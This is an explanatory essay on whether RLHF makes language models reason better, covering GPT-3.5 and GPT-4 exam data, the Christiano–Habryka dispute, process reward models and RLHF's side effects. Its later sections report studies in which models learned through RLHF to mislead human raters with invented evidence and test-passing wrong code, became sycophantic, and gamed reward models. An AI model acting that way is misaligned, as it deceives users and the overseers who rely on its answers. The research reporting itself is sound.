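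Comparing this pair tests whether a reward model and PPO improve on a cruder use of human ratings, not whether human feedback helps at all. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains that OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on answers that people had written and on model answers that people had scored highly. Imitating highly scored answers is a simple form of learning from human feedback, close to the filtering that can approximate RLHF's ideal result.

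The improvement seems to have been modest. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, told users that text-davinci-003 "scores higher on human preference ratings without being fundamentally more capable" than its base model, as The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* reported in November 2022. In the discussion of his essay *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Paul Christiano, who had led early work on RLHF at OpenAI, wrote that the comparisons he had seen showed real but modest differences between the two models. Another participant in that discussion described text-davinci-003 as only a little more accurate on standard tests. None of these statements considers reasoning separately, so human feedback may have improved performance on multi-step problems, but they give no sign of a large gain.

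An example in The Decoder shows the kind of change users noticed. The prompt asks for backend frameworks that could run a web application, with their pros and cons. The older model lists three frameworks and adds that each has its own pros and cons. The newer model gives the advantages and disadvantages of each framework it suggests. The second answer is much more useful because it responds to the whole request, but it doesn't require a longer chain of inference.

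Even a measured difference in reasoning would be hard to attribute to PPO. According to OpenAI's index of its models, quoted in the discussion of Christiano's essay, the company generally used the best datasets available at the time of training, so models could differ in data as well as method. One participant wondered whether text-davinci-003 had also been pretrained differently.

Comparing the original GPT-3 with text-davinci-003 or ChatGPT is harder still, because the base model also changed. The GPT-3.5 base was trained on a large amount of code, which plausibly improved its reasoning, since programs consist of exact steps that depend on earlier steps. But other things changed at the same time, and we can't separate their effects by comparing the releases. We therefore can't credit RLHF with everything ChatGPT could do that GPT-3 could not.

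### Did RLHF research speed up AI?

A dispute among AI safety researchers involves the same problem of attribution. Christiano had worked on RLHF to make AI safer, but critics argued that it mainly made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano answered them in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release.

His case for the research was that people can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until someone has implemented the basic solutions. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge, also need a way to learn from expensive human evaluations. As for the harm, he thought RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, since imitation worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted it anyway once it became commercially important. He added that holding it back would lead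 people to underestimate what AI could do, making progress more abrupt when they found out.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the replies to the essay. He thought RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a great deal between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was trained as a conversational assistant, ordinary users could easily access it, and the public had not noticed how good language models had already become. He expected that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

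Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the money than they had thought. Habryka was counting all spending on AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was happy to accept that. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly towards building artificial general intelligence. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks by his estimate.

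The remaining disagreement was about how well companies could have managed without RLHF. Habryka thought that writing good training dialogues would have been much harder, and that RLHF gave developers finer control, for example over controversial statements. He soon found what looked like a natural experiment in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which had become notorious for hostile replies. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that the best alternative to RLHF had produced a commercially unviable product.

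This evidence is weaker than it looks because it depends on a guess about Microsoft's methods. A participant in the same exchange pointed out that Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002, which was also trained without PPO, did not. This suggested that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. Another reply tried to reconcile the two sides by proposing that RLHF might do little to improve a model's good answers but a lot to prevent bad ones, which matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to release a product. If so, RLHF could be extremely important for business while barely changing accuracy on a test.

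That would fit the results for InstructGPT. Neither Habryka nor Christiano based his argument on better reasoning. Habryka's argument was about control and commercial appeal. Christiano wrote that RLHF did not seem to increase the capabilities most directly relevant to risk, but that it affected them indirectly by making AI more useful.

Another critic argued that Christiano's work had made no difference if companies would have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano replied that most work in science and engineering mainly makes things happen sooner, and that this matters a lot. But he conceded that timing was also the best argument against the value of his research. Most of the follow-up work that RLHF was supposed to enable had not worked well on GPT-3, so researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that worked with smaller models. He had expected techniques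 such as debate to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than proved necessary.

In the following weeks, after the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by 50%. In a footnote he added long after the essay appeared, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI in those years, though not the top 10, and had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He still thought RLHF was great, but said people overestimated how differently it made systems behave compared with the training methods developers would otherwise have used.

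## Does the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 show that human feedback improves reasoning?

People who credit RLHF with making language models reason often compare GPT-3 with GPT-4. GPT-3, released in 2020, continued text and needed careful prompting to answer a question. GPT-4, released in March 2023, explained its steps, passed professional exams and solved most grade-school word problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes GPT-4's gains on the benchmarks of its time as dramatic. OpenAI pretrained both models to predict the next token, and RLHF was the most visible change. RLHF could also plausibly improve reasoning, since even a small gain in reliability at each step adds up over a long problem.

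People rarely state the whole argument, but prominent people have defended parts of it. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka treated RLHF as nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Lex Fridman in March 2023 that methods such as RLHF "also help you make much more capable models", according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*.

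Most of what Altman said in that interview suggests that human feedback made the model easier to use rather than better at reasoning. He said that the base model already does very well on evaluations and can pass tests but isn't easy to use, and that RLHF makes it useful with remarkably little data. When Fridman asked why a little human guidance makes a model seem so much better, Altman suggested that ease of use matters a lot "even if the base capability was there before". He also traced GPT-4's reasoning to pretraining, saying that it had somehow come "out of ingesting human knowledge".

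Altman's main claim, then, was that RLHF makes a model easier to use. If he was right, RLHF turns a model that continues a question into one that answers it, and it may help users get a good answer on the first try. Neither effect requires a new ability to reason. In an explainer on its technology, OpenAI similarly says that pretraining teaches a model to "predict, reason, and solve problems", while post-training makes it useful and safe and aligns it with human preferences.

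### What else changed between 2020 and 2023

Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-4 doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because much else changed between them. OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement, *GPT-4* (2023), that it had rebuilt all its deep learning software over the previous two years and designed a supercomputer with Microsoft's cloud division. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, was a test run of the new system. GPT-4 learned from licensed data as well as public text, and it can take images as input.

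We don't know how large most of these changes were. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from more compute, better data or better methods.

OpenAI disclosed one step it took specifically to improve mathematical reasoning, which was to include part of the training sets of GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (harder problems) in GPT-4's pretraining data. These made up a tiny fraction of GPT-4's total training data, and OpenAI checked that the GSM8K test questions were not included. GPT-4 solved 92% of those test questions, compared with 57% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI advised readers to treat the 92% as falling between ordinary few-shot performance and the result of tuning a model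 for that test.

That 92% came from base GPT-4, before any RLHF, as did the other results in OpenAI's main benchmark table. One of those results was for DROP, a reading test with simple arithmetic on which human feedback had not improved InstructGPT's score. GPT-3 had scored 35 on DROP with examples in the prompt, and base GPT-4 scored 81. RLHF can't explain any of that increase, because neither model had been trained with it. About a fifth of the DROP questions had leaked into GPT-4's pretraining data, but the model did just as well on the others.

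OpenAI's forecasts of coding ability also point to pretraining. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems that a program can check, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the pass rate followed an approximate power law in the computing used for training, C:

−E[log(pass rate)] = α × C^(−k).

The average is over a set of problems, and α and k are positive constants that OpenAI fitted to smaller models. If extra computing halves the left-hand side, then on a problem that the smaller model solved 25% of the time, the larger model would typically succeed 50% of the time, since log 0.5 is half of log 0.25.

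Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI used this formula to predict its pass rate from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty and made a prediction for each group. The one prediction it published in detail was very accurate, and the others were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. A forecast based only on training compute therefore came close to GPT-4's actual coding ability, so little of that ability, as measured by this test, can be attributed to RLHF.

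In *Impressions from base GPT-4*, a user who had access to the base versions of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reports a similar change. The first two produced a lot of nonsense on technical topics, the user writes, while base GPT-4 could follow the discussion and made mistakes that looked more like typos or factual slips than conceptual errors. This is one person's impression, but unlike the popular argument, it compares base models with base models.

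### GPT-3.5 already had RLHF

The best-known evidence of GPT-4's progress is its result on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for American lawyers. GPT-3.5 scored 213 out of 400, which OpenAI placed around the 10th percentile of human candidates. GPT-4 scored 298, around the 90th percentile.

The GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI tested was a standard version of ChatGPT, which had already been through RLHF. Both models therefore had human feedback, so adding it can't explain the jump. Better RLHF might explain part of it, since OpenAI had spent six months aligning GPT-4, using lessons from ChatGPT and from outside experts who tried to make the model misbehave. But when OpenAI discussed a test of truthfulness in the announcement, it wrote that it had applied the same RLHF process to both models.

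The 90th-percentile estimate is disputed. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, argues that it relies on people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. The preprint puts GPT-4 at about the 63rd percentile of first-time candidates, and at about the 42nd on the essays. The researchers who made the original estimate reject the lower ranking, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. The choice of human comparison group hardly matters to the question of what caused the improvement, because GPT-4 still scored 85 points more than GPT-3.5.

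Other exams showed smaller gains. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) reports that on a university exam, the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT earned 20.5 points out of 40 and the GPT-4 version earned 24, about the same as the average student. The paper also notes that OpenAI's exam results were hard to replicate because the questions were not available.

A more direct check is to compare GPT-3.5 after RLHF with GPT-4 before RLHF. If human feedback were the main source of exam ability, GPT-3.5 should do better. OpenAI did not publish this comparison, but it published enough figures to make it for nine exams whose scores convert easily to the percentage of questions answered correctly. The GRE is an American entrance test for graduate school, and the AMC exams are mathematics competitions for school students.

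| Exam | GPT-3.5 with RLHF | Base GPT-4 | GPT-4 with RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRE, quantitative | 43% | 58% | 68% |
| GRE, verbal | 60% | 88% | 90% |
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 40% | 52% | 63% |
| Medical knowledge self-assessment | 53% | 78% | 75% |
| Sommelier theory, introductory | 80% | 91% | 92% |
| Sommelier theory, certified | 58% | 83% | 86% |
| Sommelier theory, advanced | 46% | 75% | 77% |
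| AMC 10 | 24% | 28% | 24% |
| AMC 12 | 20% | 20% | 32% |
| Average | 47% | 63% | 67% |

Base GPT-4, which had not yet been trained with human feedback, did better than GPT-3.5 on eight of the nine exams and tied on the other. On average, its lead over GPT-3.5 was about four-fifths as large as the finished GPT-4's. The GPT-3.5 figures may be off by a point or two because of the conversion, which is far too little to change the pattern.

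The pattern is clearest on exams that mainly require knowledge, such as those in medicine and wine. After RLHF, GPT-4 gained 10 points on the quantitative GRE and 12 on the chemistry olympiad. These gains would be important if they also appeared on other tests of reasoning.

### The same model before and after RLHF

In an appendix to the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI compared the base model with the RLHF version on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially changed the base model's capability.

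The averages don't show how much the results differed between individual exams. The RLHF model did better than the base model on 13 exams and worse on 15. Its largest gain and largest loss were both on Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which are college-level exams for American high-school students. The score rose from 58.3% to 71.7% in AP Chemistry and fell from 90.0% to 76.7% in AP Microeconomics.

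Many of these changes could be due to chance, because most of the exams have fewer than 100 questions and OpenAI sampled one explanation per question. The increase from 20% to 32% on the AMC 12 is three questions out of 25. If we treat the two models' results as independent, chance could move the difference between the overall averages by about 3 points either way. The data therefore rule out a large average gain but not a small one.

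The six mathematics exams are the closest thing to a test of multi-step reasoning in OpenAI's comparison. The table gives the number of correct answers, calculated from OpenAI's percentages and question counts.

| Exam | Questions | Base GPT-4 | GPT-4 with RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT Math | 58 | 53 (91.4%) | 50 (86.2%) |
| GRE, quantitative | 40 | 23 (57.5%) | 27 (67.5%) |
| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 30 (66.7%) | 26 (57.8%) |
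| AP Statistics | 40 | 24 (60.0%) | 25 (62.5%) |
| AMC 10 | 25 | 7 (28.0%) | 6 (24.0%) |
| AMC 12 | 25 | 5 (20.0%) | 8 (32.0%) |
| All six | 233 | 142 | 142 |

The average of the six percentages rises from 53.9% to 55.0%, but the two models answered the same number of questions correctly. With 233 questions, chance could hide a real difference of several points in either direction. The two AMC exams add very little evidence, because each question has five options. A model that guessed would get about 20%, and would score 8 or more out of 25 about one time in nine.

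The best evidence in the appendix that RLHF improves reasoning comes from chemistry and physics. On the chemistry olympiad, AP Chemistry and AP Physics 2 combined, the number of correct answers rose from 94 to 113 out of 165. Those exams involve calculation, and a rise that large would be somewhat surprising by chance alone. But anyone who searches 28 exams for a subject that improved is likely to find one. On the two AP economics exams, which also require some working out, the number of correct answers fell from 52 to 46 out of 60. Together with the flat result in mathematics, this makes a general improvement in reasoning unlikely, though RLHF could have helped with particular kinds of problem.

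OpenAI wrote more bluntly in its announcement that GPT-4's capabilities seem to come mainly from pretraining and that RLHF does not improve exam performance: "without active effort, it actually degrades it". The two models therefore tied after OpenAI had worked to prevent an alignment tax. The company didn't explain what this work involved, though mixing pretraining text into RLHF, as it had done for InstructGPT, is an obvious possibility.

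### Was the comparison fair?

The prompts provided much of the guidance that we might otherwise expect from post-training. OpenAI's example prompt contains five solved problems, each with a written explanation followed by the letter of the answer. For a new problem, the model then writes its own explanation, of up to 512 tokens, before choosing a letter. The examples therefore showed the base model that it should answer the question, what layout to use, and that it should reason in writing first.

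This is a strength of the design for measuring ability, because it removes most of the difference in ease of use. For the same reason, the result doesn't describe what users would have experienced. OpenAI noted that base GPT-4 needs careful prompting even to answer a question.

Five worked examples, with no change to the weights, were enough for the base model to make up the difference on these exams. This is what we would expect if RLHF elicits an ability that pretraining has already produced. Someone could reasonably count writing out the steps without being asked as part of reasoning well, and by that definition the test gave RLHF no credit for a real contribution. That contribution matters to anyone who simply types in a question.

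The prompt may also have suited the base model better than the RLHF model. A list of solved exam problems resembles a document the base model could have seen in pretraining, while RLHF trained the other model to respond to users' requests. If the format lowered the RLHF model's score, the comparison understates its ability. OpenAI did not report results using the best prompt for each model.

Leaked questions are a smaller concern. OpenAI found that GPT-4's training data contained 35% of the quantitative GRE questions, but between 4% and 10% of the questions on each of the other five mathematics exams. Both versions also had the same pretraining, so leaked questions should have helped both.

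A more serious limitation is that OpenAI didn't compare the two models on free-response questions, explaining that its method for those probably favours a model that can follow instructions. The appendix therefore has no results for essays, long derivations or programs. The bar exam, the most famous example of GPT-4's progress, is missing from this most direct test of what RLHF contributed, because half of its score comes from written work. The comparison also can't show whether human feedback helps a model organise a long argument.

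The appendix also doesn't measure coverage, because OpenAI sampled only one explanation per question. Even with repeated sampling, lucky guesses would soon have dominated the results on multiple-choice exams.

### Where RLHF did change the results

TruthfulQA tests whether a model can choose a true statement over false ones that sound familiar. Base GPT-4 did only slightly better on it than GPT-3.5, but the RLHF version did much better. In the safety section of the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI wrote that its work on false statements had raised accuracy from 30% for an earlier version to about 60%.

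OpenAI had trained GPT-4 directly to avoid untrue and invented claims. It gathered ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as untrue and collected extra comparisons to train the reward model. It also used GPT-4 to produce comparisons for tasks where answers should use only information in the prompt. GPT-4 wrote an answer, listed any invented claims in it, rewrote the answer without them and checked the new version. If the check found no invented claims, the original and the rewritten answer became a pair for the reward model. Otherwise, the process could repeat up to five times.

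Choosing a true statement over a popular one often takes little inference. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-4 correctly answers that you can teach an old dog new tricks. Another asks about an American rock singer named Elvis who was the son of an actor. GPT-4 answers "Presley", but Presley's father was not an actor, and the right answer is Perkins. The second question requires checking the obvious answer against a clue, which GPT-4 still failed to do after RLHF. Two examples can't establish a pattern, but they illustrate how a model can become more truthful without becoming better at inference. OpenAI also didn't check whether TruthfulQA questions had appeared in its RLHF data.

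The other clear effect was a loss of calibration. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. Base GPT-4 was highly calibrated on a sample of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, but its calibration was much worse after post-training.

The training objectives suggest a reason. Suppose that, for a certain kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time. If the model gives A a probability of q, its average pretraining loss on the answer is

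−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q).

The loss is lowest, at 0.67, when q is 0.6. A more confident model, with q at 0.92, has a loss of 1.06. Pretraining therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards the true frequencies.

RLHF has no comparable incentive. Suppose the reward model scores A one point higher than B, and β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.5. The formula for the ideal policy then multiplies the odds of A to B by exp(2), or 7.39, which raises A's probability from 60% to 92%. The model has become overconfident, since A is still right only 60% of the time. But A was already the more likely answer, so a model that always picks its first choice will get as many questions right as before. OpenAI didn't identify the cause of the change in GPT-4, but an effect of this kind would fit both of its findings, that the probabilities changed a great deal and that average exam accuracy hardly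 changed.

Human preferences are a third way to measure progress, and the results differ from exam scores. OpenAI's labellers compared answers to 5,214 user prompts without knowing which model wrote each answer. They preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 on 70.2% of the prompts, and to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a newer version, on 61.1%. All three models had been trained with RLHF. By contrast, labellers had preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time.

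The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and labellers. Still, post-training an existing model seems to have impressed labellers more than the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 did, although the move to GPT-4 improved exam scores much more. OpenAI said that the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can be subtle in casual conversation and appears when a task is complex enough.

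### Post-training after GPT-4's release

GPT-4 kept improving after its launch, and post-training is more likely to explain these later gains. In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* (2024), Dwarkesh Patel observed that the then-current GPT-4 had an Elo score about 100 points higher than the original and asked whether post-training was responsible. Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT and the work on PPO, replied that most of the gain came from post-training. He listed more and better data, repeated rounds of releasing a model and collecting new feedback, and changes in the kinds of judgement that annotators supplied. He said that together these improved the model as much as a sizeable increase in computing would have.

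Schulman's account is first-hand testimony that post-training can improve a model substantially, but it is not specifically about RLHF or reasoning. He did not say how much of the gain came from RLHF and how much from supervised fine-tuning. Elo scores for chatbots usually come from people choosing between two answers, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. A model can gain that lead by explaining things more clearly or refusing less often, as well as by reasoning more accurately.

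Schulman's account of GPT-4's development is more informative about the model's abilities. The base model finished training in August 2022, seven months before GPT-4's release, and OpenAI soon fine-tuned it with the methods it was already using for its instruction-following models. The first versions occasionally gave what Schulman called "amazing outputs", but they were unreliable. They often made things up and sometimes gave "pretty unhinged" replies. The model could therefore produce excellent answers early on, and much of the remaining work went into making good behaviour consistent, which could easily feel to a user like a gain in intelligence.

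He also gave an example of a change that needed little data. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim that they had sent an email or could call a taxi. About 30 examples explaining the model's limits were enough to correct this, and the correction carried over to many abilities that the examples didn't mention. Such a small set of examples probably changed which existing knowledge the model applied, rather than teaching it many new facts.

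Patel asked Schulman whether models would get better at reasoning by training on the chains of thought that led them to correct answers, or by doing more computation when they answer a question. Schulman expected the best results from combining the two, and did not suggest collecting more human preferences.

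## Can human judgement reward good reasoning?

People can judge the steps in a solution as well as its final answer, as a mathematics teacher does when marking an exam. A reward model can learn from feedback on the final answer, called outcome supervision, or on each step, called process supervision. A program can check a numerical answer, but steps written in ordinary language usually need a reader who understands them, so human judgement should be most useful for assessing the steps.

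### Marking the steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two approaches using a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights and about 7,100 grade-school problems from GSM8K. In the version with the least human input, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, a program kept those with the right final number, and the model trained on them. This cycle, repeated several times, was an early form of RLVR, not RLHF. In the version with more human input, the model learned to imitate full solutions that people had written.

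The researchers also trained two reward models. They trained the outcome reward model to predict whether a solution would end in the right number, and the process reward model on 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first serious mistake. Both could help choose among 96 solutions to a test problem, or supply the reward for further training.

The researchers counted wrong final answers and also had people look for wrong steps in 200 solutions with right final answers from each of the main models.

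| Training | Method of choosing among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
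| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on the process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on human solutions improved the working but barely improved the final answers, although each solution supplied hundreds of tokens to learn from, compared with one to four for a bare number. In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice each time he goes out, which he does three times a day. The model trained only on final answers correctly answered that he uses 12 masks in two days, but its working included the claim that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". The size of the difference is uncertain because the people reading the solutions often disagreed. The 19.8% in the first row would be 7.9%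 if an error counted only when both readers saw it, and 31.7% if one reader was enough.

The outcome reward model was trained only on final-answer labels, yet its predictions matched people's step labels more often (85%) than they matched those final-answer labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier to learn than working out the answer internally. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. In other settings, bad behaviour can produce a well-rated outcome, for instance when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

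### Let's Verify Step by Step

OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) started from base GPT-4, before any RLHF, and trained it further on mathematical text. Labellers then marked the steps of its solutions to MATH problems as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The training set contained about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. To make the best use of the labellers' time, the researchers mainly showed them solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer.

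The process reward model gives each step a probability of being correct and multiplies these to score the whole solution. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 82%. If one step falls to 20%, the score drops to 17%, so a single bad step can give a long solution a low score.

When the process reward model chose from as many as 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It beat both an outcome reward model and majority voting, and its lead grew as the number of solutions increased. The researchers also tested all three methods on 234 questions from science and mathematics exams published after they assembled the pretraining data. With 100 solutions per question, the process reward model got 72.9% right, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

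These two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the comparison was not quite fair. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large process reward model replaced the human labellers and every small reward model trained on the same solutions. Process supervision still did better at every amount of data. They think Uesato and colleagues found similar final accuracy because a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision. Step labels also make the learning problem easier. Most solutions to a hard problem contain an error, so a reward model learns much more from a label showing that the solution failed at step six than from one showing only that it failed.

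The reward model improved the choice among GPT-4's solutions but not GPT-4's ability to write them, because the researchers deliberately did no reinforcement learning and kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed. Some of the solutions the reward model found were to problems that GPT-4 solved only a few per cent of the time. At a success rate of 2%, 1,860 attempts would include about 37 correct solutions among more than 1,800 wrong ones, and a majority vote would usually miss them. Human judgement was therefore a very pure form of elicitation here, used only to select single answers from those GPT-4 could already produce.

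Lightman and colleagues called the result a negative alignment tax, since the method that rewards reasoning that people endorse was also more accurate. They did not know whether this would hold outside mathematics.

### What became of process reward models

Human step labels are expensive, and later work has mostly replaced them. *PRO-Step* (2026), which applies process rewards to models that look up documents, describes this change. One popular method scores a step by running the model many times from that point to finish the solution. If six of eight continuations reach the known answer, the step scores 75%. Newer "generative" process reward models generate a written rationale before a verdict.

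The automatic labels are cheap, but they use continuations to measure whether a step tends to lead to the right answer, whereas a person judges whether the step is valid. A false step can score well if the model usually corrects it later. Much of what researchers now call process supervision is therefore outcome supervision applied to individual steps, with no human judgement of the reasoning. The same is true in tasks where a model takes actions. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, so researchers estimate its value from the eventual outcome.

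Process reward models also typically fail to generalise to mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than a general language model prompted to criticise each step, according to findings cited in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025). Researchers have still kept extending them to medicine, science and, in *BioPRM* (2026), the written procedures of biology experiments.

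Using reward models that score reasoning steps to train a policy is riskier than using them to choose among finished solutions. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy trained directly on their scores can exploit systematic flaws in the reward model without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* likewise argues that models that score steps can be gamed just as models that score answers can. One response is to label the steps with formal verification tools, which check logic mechanically. This removes the human judge, but only where the logic can be formalised.

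### When approval and correctness come apart

Most RLHF has no step labels. People compare whole answers, and they may prefer a wrong one because it sounds surer. Suppose raters give a confident wrong answer a reward of 1.0 and a hesitant right answer 0.6, and the model starts out right 20% of the time. The reweighting formula multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/β). With β at 0.5, the factor is 7.39 for wrong answers and 3.32 for right ones, so the new share of right answers is

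0.2 × 3.32 / (0.2 × 3.32 + 0.8 × 7.39) = 0.10.

Training has halved the model's accuracy while raising its average reward. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.1, accuracy falls to about 0.5%. Coverage, the chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts, also falls, from 97% before training to 82% in the first case and 7% in the second.

The effect of training on accuracy depends on how often raters catch wrong answers. Suppose they score a wrong answer 0 when they notice the error and 1.0 when they don't, and the reward model learns the average. If they catch 40% of errors, wrong answers earn 0.6, the same as right answers, and training leaves accuracy unchanged. If they catch 70%, wrong answers earn only 0.3, and the share of right answers rises from 20% to 31%. Human feedback can thus improve reasoning even when raters are fallible, but only on problems where they catch enough of the errors,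 which is least likely on hard problems.

Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues tested whether human judgement can reward good reasoning in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages and its solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, the model was more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. The model had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, and to write incorrect programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

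The raters would presumably have caught more errors with more time or better tools. Uesato and colleagues also expected process-based feedback to need better human understanding, and suggested expert raters, training, and help from other AI systems, including debates between them. But a model trained against better judges also gets practice at convincing them, so the benefit depends on spotting errors getting easier faster than hiding them does.

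### Sycophancy

Raters also like to hear that they are right. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that all five assistants they tested were sycophantic, meaning that they tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and changed it. In one set of human preference data, raters were more likely to prefer an answer that agreed with the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

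Sycophancy damages reasoning because a sycophantic model may give up a valid conclusion under mild pressure. RLHF is not the only cause, since Sharma and colleagues saw some sycophancy before reinforcement learning began. Jerry Wei and colleagues, in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), found that instruction tuning also increased it, and that models would endorse plainly false sums if the user did. They reduced it with a short round of fine-tuning on examples in which the user's opinion was unrelated to whether a claim was true.

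Later models have had the same problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, and explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal holding sycophancy in check. Later that year Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, and that participants rated the flattering replies higher in quality. As long as people prefer flattery, a reward model that predicts their preferences accurately will reward it, and more preference data of the same kind won't fix the problem.

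### Too much of a good reward

A reward model is also only an estimate of what people prefer, and a policy trained hard enough against it will produce answers that it overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then trained policies to maximize the smaller models' scores. As training continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

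For reinforcement learning, the true reward roughly followed

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The peak comes at d = exp(a/b − 1). If a were 1 and b were 0.4, the true reward would be highest at a divergence of about 20 and would be back where it started at about 148. Larger reward models and more preference data allowed more training before the decline.

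The simplest remedy is to stop training early, and another is to collect new comparisons of the latest policy's answers. In these experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point but did not increase the true reward at a given distance. The warning in *VeriGate* suggests that the problem persists for process reward models, which give each step a separate score that the policy can exploit.

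### Fewer kinds of answer

RLHF narrows the range of what a model writes. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning on summarising and instruction-following in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). RLHF gave better results on unfamiliar inputs, and its advantage tended to grow as the inputs became less like the training data. But the RLHF models' answers to the same prompt were much more alike.

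That may be an acceptable trade-off for a user who asks once. The loss can matter for reasoning, because repeated attempts at a problem, even 16 of them, help only if they differ. GPT-4's loss of calibration after post-training is a related effect, in which probability concentrates on the favoured answer.

Narrowing also occurs without human feedback. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) cites work on RLVR in which rewarding right answers reduced diversity, while penalising wrong ones preserved it. This makes sense because rewarding one successful solution takes probability from all the others, including correct ones, while penalising a failed solution moves its probability to the rest.

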